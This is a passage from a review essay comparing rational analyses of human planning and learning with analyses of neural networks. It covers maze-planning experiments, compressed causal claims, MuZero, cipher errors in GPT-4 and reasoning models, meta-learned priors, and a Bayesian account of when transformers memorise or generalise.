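| Awareness, obstacles hidden while moving | 280 | 508 | Distance from the path taken |
| Awareness, asked soon after planning | 204 | 244 | Distance from the best path |
| Awareness, critical mazes | 484 | 72 | Distance from the path taken |
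| Memory accuracy, critical mazes | 112 | 6 | Distance from the path taken |
| Revealing an obstacle, initial mazes | 292 | 163 | Distance from the best path |
| Revealing an obstacle, critical mazes | 181 | 94 | Overlap with routes through an empty maze |

In the initial mazes, closeness to the path predicted awareness better than the model did. In the critical mazes, which separate the two explanations, the model predicted awareness clearly better. This is good evidence that people represent distant obstacles when those obstacles affect the plan, though it comes from only four mazes. Closeness also has a considerable effect in ordinary mazes, which the original model explains only when the nearby obstacles happen to be relevant.

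### The regress problem

Ho and colleagues' program found the best simplification of a seven-obstacle maze by solving the maze for all 128 possible sets of obstacles and testing every plan in the real maze. A person who used this method to avoid planning with all seven obstacles in mind would have to plan 128 times instead of once. They would also need the complete maze to find out which parts of it they could ignore.

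Ho and colleagues reply that they use the calculation to derive what an ideal planner would represent, not to model the mental process, and they leave open how people come close to that ideal. Lieder and Griffiths answer such objections by arguing that evolution and learning have already done most of the optimising. That answer is less convincing here because every maze was new, so past experience could at most have supplied a good method for finding the right simplification.

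Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, review two ways to choose a simplified picture of a task. A planner could learn from earlier tasks to estimate which details are worth including, but they doubt that such estimates carry over easily to new tasks. The planner could also look for the best plan within a time limit, but might then waste effort on simplifications she later discards.

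Their own proposal is that people build the representation while planning. In the three-route maze, the planner starts with no obstacles in mind and imagines taking the shortest route. At each imagined step, she checks the next square on the screen. When she comes to A, she adds it to her representation and plans again from that point. Later she does the same with B, then finds the long route open. She has planned three times, her representation contains A and B, and she has never had to consider C. In the full model, she may also forget an obstacle that hasn't mattered for a while.

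The two models differ when the planner happens to imagine an unblocked route first. Suppose two routes look equally short and an obstacle blocks one of them. Under value-guided construal, she should represent the obstacle because it affects which plan is best. Under the just-in-time model, she notices it only if she imagines the blocked route first.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze data and report that their model predicted which obstacles people revealed with the mouse much better than value-guided construal did (correlations of 0.88 against 0.65 in one experiment and 0.95 against 0.74 in the other). The two models predicted memory about equally well (0.95 against 0.93).

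A second task distinguished the models more sharply. People saw a ball suspended above an array of obstacles, predicted which of five buckets it would land in, and then took a memory test. Some obstacles were certain to deflect the ball but made no difference to which bucket it landed in. Others made a large difference, but the ball would hit them only about half the time. People remembered the first kind better, as the just-in-time model predicted, whereas value-guided construal predicted the opposite. The just-in-time model's predictions correlated with people's memory at 0.84, and those of value-guided construal at −0.65.

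This is a serious problem for the idea that people represent only what affects the outcome. They seem to remember what came up in their simulation, which often, but not always, affects the outcome. A person has to imagine the ball hitting an obstacle before realising that the obstacle makes no difference. The regress problem therefore also applies to the objection that memory records everything people looked at, including things they then realised were irrelevant.

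The just-in-time method can still count as resource-rational if computation is penalized. Chen and colleagues generated 40 random mazes and scored several methods by the length of the path found, the number of obstacles represented and the number of search steps. The just-in-time method scored best under most combinations of penalties. Value-guided construal scored best only when there was no penalty for computation and a low penalty for representing obstacles. Representing every obstacle scored best when the penalty for computation was high but the penalty for obstacles was low. The just-in-time method depends on the scene staying in view and on obstacles mattering only at close range, and both conditions held in these tasks.

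### Attention spreads to the neighbours

Ho and colleagues' model assigns the same cost to every obstacle, wherever it is. Da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, present evidence that an obstacle's position matters. They reanalysed two of the earlier datasets and ran a new experiment in which people kept their eyes on the centre of the screen while planning. People were more aware of an obstacle when they were more aware of the obstacles nearest to it. Their reports were also closer to the predictions of value-guided construal when most of the relevant obstacles were on one side of the maze, left or right.

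To capture the first effect, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues averaged the original model's predictions over a "spotlight" three squares wide. This raises the score of an irrelevant obstacle among relevant ones and lowers the score of a relevant obstacle among irrelevant ones. This version fitted people's reports better, and fitting a separate width for each person helped far more. In the new dataset, the common width improved the fit over the original model by about 168 points on the BIC, a measure similar to the AIC, while the personal widths improved it by 1,655. However, each personal width was estimated from few trials, and seven participants were left out because no sensible width could be found for them.

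If this is right, the number of details in a representation is a poor measure of the effort it takes, at least for things on a screen. People may notice a second obstacle next to the first with almost no extra effort, but may need some effort to ignore one in the middle of a relevant group.

In the reports that eLife published with the article, one reviewer thought it psychologically implausible that people first form the optimal representation and then blur it, as they do in the spotlight model. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues largely agreed, and suggested that attention may instead act early, narrowing down the obstacles that a just-in-time process then selects from. Another reviewer argued that people solving a maze trace a path with their attention, which a spotlight describes badly. The researchers replied that people also represent obstacles far from the path. In its final assessment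 of *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, eLife called the methods convincing but still thought that the treatment of attention "could be refined".

A third objection was that the study relied on people's own reports of awareness, without showing that awareness affects how well they perform. In Ho and colleagues' data, awareness agrees closely with memory (a rank correlation of 0.86) and with which obstacles people revealed (0.76). But people moved through the maze faster on trials where their awareness departed further from value-guided construal. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suspect this comes from the one-sided mazes, which people solved faster for reasons outside the model. Nearly everyone did well on the task, so there was also little variation in performance to explain. Even so, the result is awkward for a theory that treats the predicted representation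 as the efficient one.

### Compressed causal claims

People also choose how much detail to include when they describe causes. An epidemiologist can record whether someone smokes or how many cigarettes a day they smoke. Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Building Compressed Causal Models of the World*, measured what the simpler description leaves out. If $C$ is the detailed cause, $\bar C$ the simplified one and $E$ the effect, the loss is

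$$I(C;E) - I(\bar C;E),$$

where they calculate the mutual information from what happens when someone sets the cause to each of its values.

Participants read about experiments on an invented insect whose larvae sometimes develop blue wings. Only 1% did so in a cold tank. The results for warm tanks varied between participants, who then rated how good it would be to include various claims in a summary. The short claim was that a warm tank causes blue wings, and the detailed one was that a warm, humid tank does. (Other participants read about invented mushrooms or rocks.)

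| Experiment | Blue wings, warm and humid | Blue wings, warm and dry | Bits lost | People who rated the short claim higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 0 | 36% |
| 1 | 85% | 70% | 0.01 | 21% |
| 1 | 98% | 70% | 0.06 | 10% |
| 2 | 55% | 55% | 0 | 39% |
| 2 | 85% | 55% | 0.04 | 10% |
| 2 | 98% | 55% | 0.11 | 2% |

On average, people preferred the short claim when it lost nothing and the detailed claim when the loss was large. A third experiment favoured loss as the explanation over causal contrast, which is how much more often the effect occurs with the cause than without it. People's preference for the short claim was about the same for two sets of results that differed in contrast but both had zero loss.

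The preference for brevity is not very strong. Even when humidity made no difference, fewer than four in ten people rated the short claim above the detailed one. Some of them may have done so because the detailed claim is misleading, since saying that a warm, *humid* tank causes blue wings suggests that humidity matters. In the second experiment, people rated the short claim before they saw the others. This removes some of the pressure to compare the claims, but the detailed claim still suggests that humidity matters. Kinney and Lombrozo also cite earlier work in which people preferred concrete explanations of single events even when the detail didn't help to predict anything.

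Their theory considers more than the number of bits lost, because losing information matters only if it would have changed a decision. Suppose a pharmacist is choosing among four headache medicines. Two contain different types of an ingredient called Reptol and help 85% and 70% of patients, while the other two contain something else and help 1%. She gains a point for stocking a medicine that meets her standard and loses a point for stocking one that doesn't. If her standard is 50%, she only needs to know which medicines contain Reptol. If it is 80%, she gains a point by stocking only the better type, but if she can't tell the types apart, she can do no better than stocking neither. Leaving out the type of Reptol loses about 0.01 bits in both cases.

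Kinney and Lombrozo predicted that people would accept the short claim more readily in the first case than in the second. They report that preferences across their five studies, with 1,964 participants, agreed with the theory. In the fourth study, which used these medicines, they excluded 408 people who failed comprehension checks, leaving 372. The main analyses showed a similar overall pattern when everyone was included.

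### World models trained on reward and value

Some artificial systems also plan in a simplified model of their task. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results. To plan, the system needs a world model, which predicts what its actions will lead to. Many earlier world models learned to predict the next image in full, including details that had no effect on the reward. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned to predict only the reward, the value of a position (the total reward to expect from there) and which moves were promising. It wasn't trained to reconstruct the board or the screen. It matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, even though AlphaZero had been given the rules to plan with.

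In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave the idea a general form, the value equivalence principle. A model $\tilde m$ is value equivalent to the real environment $m$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde m,\pi}\big[r + \gamma\, v(s') \mid s\big] = \mathbb{E}_{m,\pi}\big[r + \gamma\, v(s') \mid s\big]$$

for every state $s$, every policy $\pi$ in some chosen set and every value function $v$ in another. Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount. The two sets describe what the model is for. If they are small, many different models qualify, and some of those may be very simple. As they grow, fewer models qualify, until only the true environment is left.

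Unlike value-guided construal, this condition doesn't penalize detail. It allows a network to leave out whatever has no bearing on reward, but a large network can satisfy it and still keep the irrelevant detail. So MuZero's success shows that a planner can work without a full picture of its task, but it doesn't show that training will produce a compact one.

Leaving things out is risky when the goal might change. In the three-route maze, the representation with only A and B is ideal for the original goal. Suppose the goal then moves so that the shortest way there appears to lead through C, and the best real route takes 10 steps. A planner who left C out gets stuck and scores about 90 points less than one who kept it. Representing C subtracts only one point, so it is worth keeping if there's more than about a 1 in 90 chance that the goal will move there before she can look at the maze again.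 How much a planner should leave out therefore depends on the goals she might have later as well as her current one.

Jinke He and colleagues found a related problem with MuZero in *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023). Its learned model was unreliable for evaluating policies unlike those encountered in training, which limited how much further planning could improve its play. Ankesh Anand and colleagues reported in 2021 that training MuZero to predict more about its observations, as well as reward and value, helped it with unfamiliar levels of a game. The benefits were less consistent when the task itself was new, so keeping more detail does not fully solve the problem.

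The task was easier for people in the maze experiments because each maze had a single goal that they knew from the start. If the goal changed while the maze was still in view, they could look again and notice C. A network that has learned to ignore C still receives it as input, but may need more training before C affects its plans. The closest comparison for people would be to announce a second goal after the obstacles have disappeared, so that they have to plan from what they remember.

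## Predicting a learner from the problems it was trained on

If a network ignores an obstacle because it never mattered in training, someone who knows the training problems should be able to predict the mistake without looking inside the network. This is Anderson's rational analysis applied to a machine. The method should be easier to apply to networks than to people, because a network's developers have its training data and objective, while nobody has a record of all the problems a person has met.

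### Reusing old answers

*Précis for Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, by Dasgupta, explains why past problems should affect the answers to new ones. Exact reasoning about probabilities usually takes too much computation, so a learner saves effort by reusing the results of earlier computations, which is called amortised inference. For example, someone may already have estimated how likely a room with a sink is to contain a microwave, and how likely a room with a sink and a microwave is to contain a toaster. She can multiply the two estimates to get the probability that a room with a sink contains both appliances. In Dasgupta's experiments, people's answers to a second question about a scene depended on the first question, which suggests that they reused a summary of the earlier result.

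A learner can also reuse its work on questions that are similar, but not identical, to ones it has seen before. It does this by learning a single function from questions to answers, fitted so that the answers are good on average over the questions it meets. If the function isn't flexible enough to get every answer right, it will be most accurate on the common questions.

Suppose a medical test gives the right result for 80% of people, whether or not they have the disease. At clinic A, half of the patients have the disease, so a patient who tests positive has an 80% chance of having it. At clinic B, only 10% have it, so the chance is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. Suppose also that a doctor can remember only one probability for all positive results, and that 90% of the positive results she sees come from clinic A. The probability with the lowest average squared error is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 31%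 = 75%, which is 5 points too low for clinic A and 44 points too high for clinic B.

At clinic B, the doctor gives too little weight to how rare the disease is, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect. With a different history, she would make the opposite mistake. Suppose she instead remembers one answer per clinic, and 90% of the patients she sees from clinic A have tested positive. Her answer for clinic A is then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. She gives this answer even for a patient who tested negative, whose real chance of having the disease is 20%. Psychologists call this underreaction to evidence "conservatism".

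Researchers have found both mistakes in people, and for decades the findings seemed to contradict each other. Dasgupta reproduced both in simulations by changing the mix of earlier questions. She also ran an experiment in which people did a single kind of task, and varying their practice questions changed how they reacted to base rates and evidence. This experiment is better evidence than the simulations because she controlled the relevant part of people's history instead of guessing it.

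### Next-word prediction and simple ciphers

Neural networks amortise too, since training fits one function that the network then applies to every new input. McCoy, Yao and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to predict the mistakes of language models in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024). In their analysis, a language model's goal is to predict the next word, its environment is text from the internet, and its computational limits come from the design of the network. They first set out the idea in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), when GPT-4 was new, so their numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

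Their argument starts from Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\; P(\text{output}).$$

In a task with exactly one right answer, the first factor is zero for every other answer, so the second factor wouldn't matter if a network estimated the first perfectly. But a network's estimate is never perfect and gives wrong answers some probability, so the network can produce a wrong answer because it is more common text than the right one.

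A shift cipher, for example, replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "chanted" becomes "punagrq" and "changed" becomes "punatrq". In one test sentence, some people's names "were chanted for security reasons". Suppose a model decodes the word imperfectly and gives the first factor a value of 0.8 for "chanted" and 0.2 for "changed". If "changed" is ten times as probable in that sentence, multiplying the two factors gives relative scores of 2 for "changed" and 0.8 for "chanted", so the model would answer "changed", as GPT-4 did.

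McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, and better on common tasks than on rare ones that are no harder. They expected the probability of the input to matter less, because networks usually generalise well to new inputs. They tested five models on eleven tasks. These are some of the results for GPT-4.

| Task | What varied | Correct, more probable version | Correct, less probable version |
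|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of 13 | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | The input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

The cipher test used 100 sentences at each level of probability. The most likely were ordinary sentences such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" The middle level had some words replaced with less expected ones, and the lowest level had the same words as the middle level in shuffled order. Shuffling is a good control because it makes a sentence less probable without changing the words that the model has to decode.

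The effect of task frequency was larger still. In a large sample of web text, the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 got at least 50% of the messages right with each of these shifts and less than 3% with any other. When it failed, it often produced a famous quotation. It once answered with the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy, although the message was about a university professor.

A person who can undo a shift of 13 can presumably undo a shift of 12, so tests designed around human abilities might well have missed this weakness. But McCoy and colleagues didn't give people the same tests, and they note that people also find probable sentences easier to process. They don't claim that the models couldn't do the harder versions. GPT-4 did better when they asked it to work step by step, but was still more accurate on common shifts and likely answers.

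### Reasoning models on the same tests

Developers now also train many models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on an early model of this kind, OpenAI's o1-preview. It did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on the cipher still fell from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable.

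The effect of task frequency nearly disappeared on the original tests, perhaps because they had become too easy, but it came back on harder ones. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was clearly better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It also used far more tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) on some rare tasks than on common ones, even where its accuracy was the same. It was 100% accurate at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% accurate with the second letters, but using the second letters took much more reasoning.

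Later tests are less systematic. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, compared ordinary words with nonsense words. GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model, but it spelled out each letter when decoding. With a shift of 3, it got every ordinary text right but only 28% of the nonsense texts. The reasoning model QwQ-32B decoded none of the nonsense texts. It often rejected answers because they weren't English, and ran out of tokens before settling on one. DeepSeek-R1 decoded the one nonsense text it was given, after a long chain of reasoning with similar objections to its answers, but failed all five attempts to encode it.

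Musawi and Lu attribute the gap to memorised examples. When the model is decoding, a bias towards real English answers would also explain it. But GPT-4o showed a similar gap when encoding with a shift of 3 (64% against 4%), where the right answer is gibberish either way, so memorised pairs of words and codes are a more natural explanation there. Both explanations appeal to the training data, but they differ on what the model has stored.

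*CipherBank* (2025) tested reasoning models on other ciphers and found that they often got names wrong, which fits the theory because a name's spelling is hard to predict from context. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that a new prompting method helped most with uncommon shifts and also improved weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini on its low setting. Those models therefore still had room to improve on uncommon shifts.

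No one seems to have published a repeat of the original tests on the leading models of 2026. If those models decode nearly everything correctly, as they may, researchers would have to look for the effect in the length of the reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a wider dispute, still open, about whether such models reason reliably.

McCoy and colleagues consider o1's results consistent with their approach, because OpenAI changed the training objective and the behaviour changed accordingly. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If next-word training explains the remaining errors and reasoning training explains the improvement, almost any level of accuracy would fit the theory. The theory is easier to test when it predicts which of two equally complex tasks will be harder.

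### Training a network on realistic problems

For people, the environment is the hard part to specify. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, asked a language model to supply it. They call the approach ecologically rational analysis, and the learners it produces ecologically rational meta-learned inference (ERMI). It works as follows:

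1. A language model, Claude 2, lists pairs of real quantities in which one might predict the other, such as calorie intake and weight.
2. For each pair it makes up about 20 realistic data points. The researchers collected around 10,000 such tasks for learning functions, and produced similar sets for learning categories and for choosing between options.
3. A neural network goes through all the tasks in a set, seeing the examples in each task one after another and predicting the next answer. This is meta-learning, as with the networks that arrived at heuristics.
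4. The researchers freeze the network's weights, give it the same problems that people faced in psychology experiments, and compare its answers with theirs.

About 75% of the generated functions were straight lines, mostly rising and passing close to zero. People learn rising lines most easily, and they tend to assume a line of this kind when they guess beyond the data. The trained network showed both tendencies.

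Jagadish and colleagues compared ERMI with people in 15 experiments. Their most useful control was another meta-trained network, whose training tasks came from a hand-designed distribution. The table gives the main comparisons. The "share of people" is the estimated proportion whose choices a model explains better than its rivals do.

| Experiment | Measure | ERMI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
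| Drawing a curve through scattered points | Error in predicting people's answers | 0.017 | 0.026 (hand-designed tasks) |
| Extending the curve beyond the points | Error in predicting people's answers | 0.022 | 0.042 (hand-designed tasks) |
| Learning six types of category | Error in matching people's mistakes | 0.03 | 0.26 (hand-designed tasks) |
| A later version with the same six types | Share of people | 43% | 41% (Anderson's model of categories) |
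| Learning categories with a nonlinear rule | Share of people | 32% | 24% (comparison with remembered examples) |
| Choosing between options with two attributes | Share of people | 73% | 27% (four rivals together) |
| Choosing between options with four attributes | Share of people | 63% | 37% (four rivals together) |

ERMI does best in every row, but its lead varies a lot. On the six types of category, it practically ties with the model Anderson proposed more than thirty years ago, which has no realistic training data. In both category experiments, ERMI best explains fewer than half of the people.

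The choice experiments reuse data from Binz, Gershman and colleagues, whose networks learned under a limit on description length. ERMI has no such limit, but it learned the same two rules from the matching sets of tasks: deciding mostly by one attribute, or weighting all of them about equally. This supports the ecological account, because the structure of the tasks was enough to produce simple rules without a penalty for complicated ones. However, the tasks weren't a neutral sample, because the researchers had told the language model to produce ranked attributes for one set and positively correlated attributes for another. Networks trained on hand-designed tasks also learned the same rules.

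### Whether the tasks resemble everyday life

Jagadish and colleagues compared the generated functions with 60 real regression problems and the generated categories with a standard collection of classification datasets. The generated and real tasks had similar proportions of straight lines, similar correlations between features and a similar tendency for a few features to matter most. This makes it unlikely that the language model invented the patterns. But people usually choose what to put in a dataset because they expect one thing to predict another, while everyday life also contains many unrelated quantities.

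Another difficulty is that the method doesn't account for how often people face each problem. It requires a list of different problems, and a judgement someone makes every day need not appear in that list more often than one she makes once in her life.

The tasks also came from Claude 2, a model trained on a great deal of human writing, which may well have included the literature on how people learn functions. The request even began "I am a psychologist who wants to run a function learning experiment". If Claude 2 generated rising lines partly because psychologists like to use them, the match with human behaviour would be less impressive. The direction of a line also depends on how the relationship is described. Exam results rise with hours of study and fall with hours of idleness, and people may prefer the first description.

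Jagadish and colleagues partly answer the worry that their method just copies people. They tested language models directly as models of human choices, and ERMI predicted the choices better, so the language models' imitation of people can't account for the whole result. But they acknowledge that the generated tasks may already contain human limits, because people with those limits wrote the training text. If so, the environment in this method isn't fully separate from the minds it is supposed to explain.

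### What meta-training passes on

Jagadish and colleagues think ERMI works because the network has learned the statistics of its training tasks. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, challenge a similar claim about language learning. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) had meta-trained networks on many simple artificial languages, and the networks could then learn a new one from very few examples. McCoy and Griffiths concluded that the training had given the networks a preference for simple rules.

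An artificial language here is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. After reading "aab", a network that has learned this rule should expect only "b". Goodale and colleagues generated 5,000 languages with rules of widely varying description length. Some networks were meta-trained mostly on the simple languages and others mostly on the complex ones. If networks acquire a preference for simplicity from the languages they are meta-trained on, the first group should learn new languages better, but the two groups did equally well.

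Goodale and colleagues then meta-trained each network on a single language. Languages that need counting or a similar kind of memory, such as one with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, helped at least as much as all 5,000 together. Languages that need neither, such as those that only repeat a symbol, gave no consistent benefit. Goodale and colleagues think the networks acquired a mechanism, probably a counter, that helped them learn other languages. When they repeated the experiment with a type of network that earlier work had found unable to count, meta-training didn't help at all.

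This is strong evidence against the simplicity explanation for these networks, but the evidence for counters is indirect, because Goodale and colleagues didn't look for them inside the networks. They also note that their "complex" training favoured medium complexity, so a preference for very long rules might still do harm.

The result doesn't transfer directly to ERMI. Goodale and colleagues' meta-training produced good starting weights, which the network then changed as it learned each new language, while ERMI's weights stay fixed during a task. And ERMI's behaviour does depend on its training distribution, since networks trained on hand-designed tasks matched people less well. But the two sets of tasks may also have required different mechanisms. A better test would keep the same kinds of function and change only their proportions, for example by making most of the lines fall. If the network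 then expected falling lines, it would have absorbed the statistics. If it still learned rising lines more easily, something else would have to explain the preference. (The number of different training tasks matters as well, as a later section describes.)

### From behaviour to representations

The environment explains much of a learner's behaviour in these cases, particularly which problems are hard for it, but not everything. Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts that GPT-4 did poorly on, though both models presumably learned from similar web text.

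It is harder to infer from behaviour what a learner represents. The doctor who remembers "75%" for every positive result stores one number. A colleague who calculates each answer afresh, but wrongly believes that 43% of patients at both clinics have the disease, would also say 75%. Their answers to positive results therefore can't show which method each doctor uses. A new test with a different accuracy would, because only the colleague could work out what its results mean.

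Changing a learner's training data is more informative than only observing its behaviour. Dasgupta found that a network that represented whole sentences relied on simple shortcuts, which worked because of accidental regularities in its training data. When she added examples on which the shortcuts failed, the network learned representations that combined the meanings of words more systematically. The environment can therefore shape a representation, but she had to study the representations themselves to find out how.

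In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) use a network's training objective to predict what it will represent. They argue that a network trained to predict the next word should represent a predictive sufficient statistic, a summary of the text so far that keeps everything useful for predicting the rest. For example, to predict the next flip of a coin with an unknown bias, you only need to know how many of the flips so far were heads. After 1,000 flips, that number takes at most 10 bits, while the full record can take 1,000. Zhang and colleagues found that large language models encode one such summary of a document, the mixture of topics it covers.

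The network must therefore keep at least the summary, but it may keep more because, as with MuZero, nothing in the training penalises extra detail. Researchers who can read the number of heads from its internal state haven't shown that the order of the flips is gone. To find out whether the network has compressed its input, they also have to try to recover the details it doesn't need.

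## Transformers that switch between generalising and memorising

A network can predict the flips of a coin with an unknown bias by counting heads. But if the same few coins came up throughout its training, it can do better by working out which one it is seeing and using that coin's bias. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) used rational analysis to study when transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, adopt each strategy. They derived an equation for how the strategy depends on the variety of the training data and the length of training.

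Both strategies are forms of in-context learning, in which a network adapts its predictions to the examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. The networks that Jagadish and colleagues trained on realistic problems also learned in context.

### The tasks and the two ideal predictors

Each experiment starts from a distribution of possible tasks. The researchers drew between 4 and 4,096 tasks from it and trained a small transformer on sequences from those tasks alone. They used three kinds of task:

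- Balls and urns: a task is an urn with its own proportions of, for example, eight types of ball. The network sees balls drawn from one urn and predicts the next ball.
- Linear regression: a task is a list of weights $w$. The network sees inputs $x$ with their outputs, which are $w \cdot x$ plus some noise, and predicts the output for a new input.
- Classification: a task is an item, described by a list of numbers, with a label of 0 or 1. The network sees noisy copies of many items with their labels, then another noisy copy of one of them, and predicts its label.

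The memorising predictor, $M$, assumes that the task is one of those seen in training. The generalising predictor, $G$, assumes that it is a new draw from the distribution behind them. Both are Bayesian. They weight each task they consider possible by how well it explains the sequence so far, and average the predictions. For the urns,

$$M(k) = \sum_{d} p(d \mid \text{balls so far})\; w_d^{(k)}, \qquad G(k) = \frac{n_k + 1}{n + m},$$

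where $w_d^{(k)}$ is the share of type $k$ in training urn $d$, $n_k$ is how many of the $n$ balls so far were of that type, and $m$ is the number of types.

For example, suppose there were only two urns in training, one with 80% red balls and the other with 20%.

| Urn | Balls so far | $M$'s probability of red | $G$'s probability of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training urn, 80% red | 8 red out of 10 | 80% | 75% |
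| New urn, 60% red | 60 red out of 100 | 80% | 60% |

$M$ does better on the training urn because it already contains the exact proportions. On the new urn, its probability for the 80% urn approaches 1, and more evidence doesn't correct this.

In regression, $G$ is the ridge regression described earlier, while $M$ averages its stored weights. In classification, $G$ copies the labels of similar items in the sequence, while $M$ ignores the sequence and looks the item up in memory.

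Which predictor is more compressed depends on whether we measure the length of its procedure or the size of its summary of the sequence. $M$ has a long procedure because it has to store every training urn, but once it is clear which of 64 urns the balls come from, it needs only 6 bits to summarise the sequence. $G$ has a very short procedure but has to keep a count of each type of ball, which can take up to 37 bits for 128 balls of eight types. Wurgaft and colleagues' explanation concerns the length of the procedure.

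### Two shifts in strategy

The researchers compared each network's predictions with those of $M$ and $G$ throughout training. The networks behaved like $M$ when trained on few tasks and like $G$ when trained on many. Allan Raventós and colleagues had found the same pattern in regression in 2023.

The second shift occurs during training when the number of tasks is moderate. For example, a network trained on 64 regression tasks first came to behave like $G$ and did well on new tasks, then moved towards $M$ and did worse on them. Aaditya Singh and colleagues described this effect, known as transient generalisation, in 2023.

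Raventós and colleagues claimed that with enough tasks, further training only brings a network closer to $G$. Wurgaft and colleagues found that such networks were approaching both predictors, and seemed to be approaching $M$ faster. So a network that still generalises when training stops may not have been trained for long enough to memorise.

It may seem odd that the networks generalised at all, because training rewards accurate predictions on the training tasks, where $M$ is the best possible predictor.

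### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a choice between two hypotheses, $M$ and $G$. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of $M$ over $G$ are the sum of two terms, one for how much better $M$ predicts the training data than $G$ does, and one for how much more probable $M$ was than $G$ before seeing the data.

Let $\Delta L$ be $G$'s average loss on the training tasks minus $M$'s. An ideal Bayesian learner would gain $\Delta L$ of evidence for $M$ from every sequence, or $N \Delta L$ from $N$ sequences. Neural networks learn less efficiently. The part of their loss that training can still remove typically shrinks as a power law, $A/N^{\alpha}$. Adding up $A/n^{\alpha}$ over training gives a total proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$, so the researchers replace $N$ with $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$.

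For the prior, they assume that networks favour simple strategies. A strategy $Q$ has a prior probability proportional to $2^{-K(Q)^{\beta}}$, where $K(Q)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Putting the two terms together gives

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L - \ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

The network's prediction is then a mixture,

$$\sigma(\eta)\, M + \big(1 - \sigma(\eta)\big)\, G, \qquad \sigma(\eta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}.$$

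The three fitted parameters are $\alpha$, which sets how quickly the value of further training declines; $\beta$, which adjusts program length to reflect what is difficult for a transformer; and $\gamma$, which scales the evidence.

For example, let $\alpha$ be 0.5 and $\gamma$ be 1, so the evidence grows with the square root of $N$. Suppose $M$'s loss is 0.1 lower than $G$'s and the whole complexity term is 10.

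| Amount of training, $N$ | Loss term | $\eta$ | Weight on memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 5 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 6,400 | 8 | −2 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 22,500 | 15 | 5 | 99.3% |

The complexity term stays the same while the loss term keeps growing, so the network generalises first and memorises later. This is the trade-off in minimum description length. The compact strategy is therefore temporary if $M$'s advantage is large enough to matter within the training time.

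Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the point at which generalisation gives way:

$$N^{*} = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\, \Delta L}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

Adding training tasks makes $M$ longer. It also reduces $M$'s advantage over $G$, because the tasks cover the distribution more densely. If doubling the number of tasks doubled the complexity term in the example, $N^{*}$ would rise from 10,000 to 40,000. If it also halved $\Delta L$, $N^{*}$ would rise to 160,000. The time before generalisation fades should therefore grow faster than the number of tasks.

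Raventós and colleagues called the generalising strategy non-Bayesian, because it isn't the best one for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that it can be the Bayesian choice for a learner that starts with a preference for simplicity.

### How well the equation fits

For each kind of task and network, the researchers fitted the three parameters to 80% of the combinations of training length and number of tasks, and held out the rest. The equation predicted the networks' outputs very well on both the fitted and the held-out combinations. Over 72 sets of experiments, with 11 training runs in each, it explained an average of 97% of the variance in the regression outputs. The average rank correlation for the urns was 0.97, and the average agreement in classification was 0.92. Fitting the mixture directly at every combination would have taken over 900 parameters for many of these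 sets.

The held-out combinations came from the same grid as the fitted ones, so predicting them was probably mostly interpolation. A harder test was to train networks for much longer, up to 10 million steps with 512 urns. As predicted, generalisation lasted disproportionately longer with more urns, but in the two longest cases memorising took over later than the equation implied.

These runs also needed a learning rate that declined over time, because at a constant rate some networks levelled off before they had fully memorised. In regression, this worked when the learning rate took 500 steps to build up at the start but not when it took 5,000.

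The equation doesn't apply to the beginning of training, where it would imply that an untrained network generalises perfectly. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore left out the early steps, before any mixture of $M$ and $G$ described the network reasonably well.

Wider networks memorised more and had a lower fitted $\beta$. This makes sense if complexity constrains larger networks less. But the researchers fitted $\beta$ separately for each width, so the equation describes the effect of size without predicting it.

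### Simplicity bias and the measurement of complexity

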